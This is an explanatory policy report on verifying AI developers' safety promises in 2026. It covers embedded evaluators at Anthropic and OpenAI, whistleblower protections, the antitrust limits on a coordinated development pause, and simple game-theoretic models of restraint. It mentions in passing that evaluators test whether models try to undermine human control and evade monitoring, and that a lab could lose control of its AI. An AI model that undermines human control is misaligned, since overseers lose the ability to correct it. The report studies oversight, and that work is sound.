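| The developer, in its own reports | Almost everything the company knows | The company chooses what to include |
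| An outside auditor of a report | The report, sometimes in full, and answers to questions | Confidentiality and redactions |
| An evaluator embedded in the company | Systems, records and staff within an agreed scope | Redactions and the terms of access |
| A whistleblower | Whatever the person's job reveals | Confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal |

A developer can post a smaller bond if several kinds of checker could expose a breach. Suppose the company's own reports would reveal 10% of breaches and employees would independently reveal 20%. Together they would reveal 28%, so the developer in the example needs a bond of about $16.9 billion. Adding an embedded evaluator who independently reveals half of all breaches raises the total to 64% and lowers the bond to $4.9 billion. If redactions hide half of what the evaluator finds, the bond rises to $8.5 billion.

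Self-reports are useful, but outsiders have found serious weaknesses in them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

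Auditors can also examine the models themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it identified. But the exercise covered only four weeks, so it could not show what the companies would do with later models.

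A short visit may also give evaluators more material than they can read. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers spent a total of six days investigating OpenAI on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had AI agents do much of the analysis, and one researcher later said that the agents' findings were often wrong or left out key details.

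### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its negotiations, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

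Anthropic has since carried out most of its pledge with one evaluator. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

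METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions mean outsiders must largely trust METR's judgment. In the earlier review of four companies, the evaluators had less access and less was redacted, perhaps because they had learned fewer secrets.

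Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter cited by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators said that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the laboratory it assesses.

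OpenAI has done less than Altman pledged. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

| Assessor | Task | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six staff for four months, with access to agreed material |
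| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Faults in models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms limit both what these assessors can see and what they can publish. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team can still explain the limits of its work publicly.

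Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to test. However, it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so the committee may learn of a danger even if the public does not.

None of the four tasks examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the question most relevant to a promise. thezvi makes this objection in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and notes that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. He still thinks the four organisations are good choices and the pilots are a worthwhile first step.

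Evaluators also need an income that does not depend on pleasing the company. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, while Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi relays. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to judge it favorably.

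None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a launch. The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company that disliked a report could decline to renew them. A law could remove that choice by requiring companies to give access and letting a public body choose the evaluator.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can notice things that an evaluator with a limited scope never sees, but they need protection if they report them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

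SB 53's whistleblower protections have two important gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a secret deployment may not qualify. They also do not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely report to.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the second gap matters. In October 2026, the company fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even so, other employees may now tell evaluators less, and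 Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can choose which staff some evaluators speak to.

Money can offset part of the risk for a whistleblower. When someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays that person between 10% and 30% of what it collects. An employee who showed that a developer had lied to investors about its safeguards might earn more from the award than the job was worth. The award depends on investors having been misled, so an employee who revealed a danger that the company had honestly disclosed to them would receive nothing.

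## Can rivals lawfully agree to hold back together?

AI developers can already cooperate on safety research, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's public models in 2025. An agreement to delay products is legally much riskier, because competition law normally prohibits rivals from jointly restricting what they sell. A law that required every developer to hold back would avoid this problem. The joint statements and pledges of 2026 don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

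### What a conditional promise needs

A developer that could not keep an unconditional promise to hold back may be able to keep one that applies only if its rivals hold back too. In the earlier example, a developer's promise fails because a rival's launch raises the gain from deploying from $2 billion to $6 billion, more than the developer's reputation is worth. If the rival keeps a matching promise, the gain stays at $2 billion, which may not be worth the damage to the developer's reputation.

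In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). But if two companies each promise to stop once the other stops, both can keep their promises without either stopping. They need a shared trigger, such as a test result, that starts the delay for everyone. They also need a way to check that the others have stopped, and a response if one has not. The simplest response is to resume development, which limits what the violator gains but also ends the restraint.

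Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make this kind of cooperation more likely. They can be combined in one comparison. Let *t* be the chance that a developer's rivals will hold back if it does:

| Factor | Symbol | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *t* is high | A record of kept promises |
| Large shared gain if everyone holds back | *a* is high | Safety research that makes good use of the delay |
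| Small loss from holding back alone | *b* is not far below zero | Quick detection, so that the developer can resume |
| Small gain from racing while others hold back | *c* is low | Penalties for a breach |
| Large shared loss if everyone races | *z* is low | Better evidence of the danger |

If the developer thinks its rivals will hold back with the same probability whatever it does, holding back is better when

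*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* > *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *z*.

Suppose that *a* is $4 billion, *b* is a loss of $2 billion, *c* is $3 billion and *z* is zero. The developer should hold back only if it is more than 67% confident that its rivals will too. If quick detection halves the loss from holding back alone, the threshold falls to 50%. If a penalty also lowers the gain from racing alone to $1 billion, the threshold falls to 25%. But if racing alone were worth $5 billion and there were no penalty, the developer would race however much it trusted its rivals.

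### Coordinated pausing

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for a joint pause in 2023. As Felstead (2025) describes it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further training of it. The developer also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and does not publish related research.
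3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability, and developers add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who makes the commitment. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
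|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with each other to commission outside tests, report failures and pause | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
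| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation makes developers pause | None from obeying it |

Under the middle two versions, a developer gives up far more than if it promised to pause only for its own failures. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of a failed test in a given year, each member faces a 67% chance of at least one pause. The effect depends heavily on how the agreement defines a similar model. A narrow definition would let rivals continue with slightly different systems, while a broad one could let one company's failure stop the whole industry.

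OpenAI's Charter promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead points out that assisting a rival would probably require an agreement, which could violate antitrust law.

### Why a joint delay can break the law

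Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, and a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

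Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, but few companies would want to be the first to test this in court.

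The most effective agreements are also the easiest to challenge in court, because the terms that help a pause hold, such as a firm commitment, a duty to report failed tests, inspections and penalties, are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. If a court found that an illegal pause had cost customers $2 billion, it would triple the damages to $6 billion, and the customers could collect the full amount from any one member.

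European law also covers joint delays. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. It allows an exception if an agreement promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition. Preventing a disaster would benefit customers along with everyone else, but the companies would have to prove that their pause had this benefit.

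An agreement between rivals can be unlawful even when they are cooperating on a public benefit. Carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions then agreed not to go beyond what the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence pourrait les rattraper*. AI developers would run a similar risk if they agreed not to exceed a shared safety standard. They should be free to compete by being safer than the standard.

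### Possible defences and exemptions

Developers could argue that a delay is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. American courts permit some such restrictions under the *ancillary restraints* doctrine. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes the doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophic risks. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the laboratories had weakened their position by talking about a slowdown, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect.

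For example, two developers could build a test for models that evade human control and agree that neither will release a new model until it passes. A court might accept a two-month delay while they finish the test, but a delay that continued long afterwards would be harder to defend.

Other routes require help from the government:

| Route | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review | A statement of whether the department intends to sue over a proposed agreement | The department can change its mind |
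| New agency guidelines | A promise to weigh the benefits of a safety pause | States and private parties can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, and a way to avoid triple damages | It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence for voluntary agreements approved by the government | The agreement must serve national defence |
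| A new exemption | Protection written for AI safety | Congress has to pass it |

Felstead suggests amending the research act to cover pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted a separate exemption for companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. That wording would let one developer warn another about a dangerous capability, but it does not clearly cover an agreement to stop development.

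A law that required pauses would be simpler, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. Developers may also lobby for such a law together, as the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, makes tentative proposals for domestic regulation. It defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability.

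In 2026, the government held back two rivals without any agreement between them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought it had similar capabilities. Fortune also reported that officials had few rules for these decisions and explained little, so developers could not easily plan around them.

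### What American officials have said

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had given some protection to companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and to joint research that had at least three independent rivals. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies began a public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by the summer. Restoring the old limits would do little to protect the leading AI developers, which together have most of the market.

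In September, Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety with each other for several weeks, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to do so.

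Other officials were more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that any leading laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

These statements are less reassuring about a joint slowdown than they may seem. Several experts cited a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq points out that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement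 to slow the release of new capabilities would need special protection.

### Hidden breaches and large groups

A lawful agreement could still fail if members cheated without being noticed. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), by the economist George Stigler, examines how firms in a cartel catch members who secretly cut their prices. A firm that loses customers cannot easily tell whether a rival has cheated or it was just unlucky. Stigler observed that cheating in a cartel is easiest to detect when buyers, such as governments, open the bids in public.

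A simplified cartel model shows why the number of members matters. Suppose *N* firms share a profit equally for as long as they all keep an agreement. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit until the others notice, after *k* years, and then competition leaves nobody with any profit. If *d* is again the yearly discount factor, each firm keeps the agreement when

1/*N* ≥ 1 − *d*^*k*.

The longest that cheating can go unnoticed before it pays is therefore:

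| Members | With *d* = 0.9 | With *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 46 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 21 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 2 months |

Each member of a large group receives a smaller share by not cheating, so the group must catch cheating sooner. The right-hand column better fits a developer that expects one company to win the market soon. These figures are only a rough guide to AI, because a developer that cheated could keep its lead even after the others caught it.

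Gan notes that a lab can improve its chance of winning by advancing in secret, even when all the others comply. An agreement that covered only public releases would be easier to monitor but would not address dangers from internal use.

In ordinary markets, regulators worry when rivals share plans because the information helps a cartel detect cheating. A safety agreement has to let members detect cheating without helping them fix prices. An outside auditor could tell every member whether a rival had paused, while keeping that rival's prices, customers and planned release dates confidential.

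### What companies and their employees proposed in 2026

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the full text and 1,224 signatures. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They do not ask for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

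By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed the letter. Its wording was deliberately mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that it understated the danger. thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow down together, but neither they nor their employers promised to slow down.

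Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination between companies on the pace of development, and finally international cooperation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that Altman and Elon Musk joined the call the same day. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Nobody committed to coordination between companies, the step most likely to violate competition law.

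Mark Zuckerberg answered that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. But that incentive is weak when a model mainly endangers people who do not use it.

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and does not mention the speed of development.

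The accord could still make AI safer if the audits lead companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model of three competing labs, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of each lab's computing power lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The labs undo part of the benefit by racing harder, increasing the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. If a common rule also limited that share, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 4%.

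OpenAI's later proposal does address pace. It would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards at set levels of capability. But perplexity, one of the measures it suggests, would be a poor shared trigger, because two equally capable models from different laboratories might score on opposite sides of the limit.

| Statement or proposal | What it commits anyone to | Consequence of a breach |
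|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement, June | Nothing firm; it expects to slow down if others do so verifiably | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing; it is a request to the government | None |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, with a matching promise from OpenAI | None specified |
| White House Accord, September | Four layers of controls and audits, and regular meetings | None |
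| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing yet | OpenAI leaves open who would enforce them |

None of these contains all three parts of a working conditional promise. OpenAI's proposal suggests a trigger, and the evaluators could help check compliance, but no company has agreed on what would happen if another went ahead.

### Would it protect the leading companies?

Ferguson suspects that large companies want to keep out smaller ones. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the request a pretext for a cartel. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the safety tests Amodei wants with letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

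Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that all the signatories he knows are sincere. But a sincere proposal can still harm smaller competitors. If safety approval cost $50 million, it would take 0.1% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but half that of a company that brings in $100 million.

A limit on the most capable models would stop the leaders from moving further ahead and give smaller companies time to catch up, although no company could overtake the leaders by exceeding the limit. The fairest rule would therefore come from a public authority and apply only above a high level of capability, so companies below that level would avoid most of the cost.

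### Foreign rivals and open models

An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and officials fear losing their lead to China, where open-weight models are catching up.

This is a strong objection to a long American pause, but it doesn't rule out a short one. If the American companies were 12 months ahead, they could use part of that time for safety work and stay ahead. Gan calculates that a common rule limited to a 12-month delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A longer delay would require foreign developers to join. The July letter asks for an international effort, and thezvi's account of it includes a suggestion to begin with just the United States and China.

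Openness could even slow the race under some conditions. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes what it learns about capabilities, they all slow to the pace of the common rule because none can get ahead. In practice, labs often publish late and incompletely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals. The result also doesn't cover misuse, because the danger in the model is a lab losing control of its AI.

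### The benefits that people would wait for

Better AI might speed up medical research or make workers more productive, so a delay could lead to more deaths as well as financial losses. Financial markets also depend on the industry's growth. Axios reports that about 40% of the value of the US stock market is now tied to AI.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on its length and on how much risk it removes. Suppose the next models would bring $1 trillion a year in benefits. A six-month delay would cost $500 billion, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by at least five percentage points. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, half a percentage point would be enough. People would still have the existing models during the delay, and developers could run them on some of the computing power freed from capability research.
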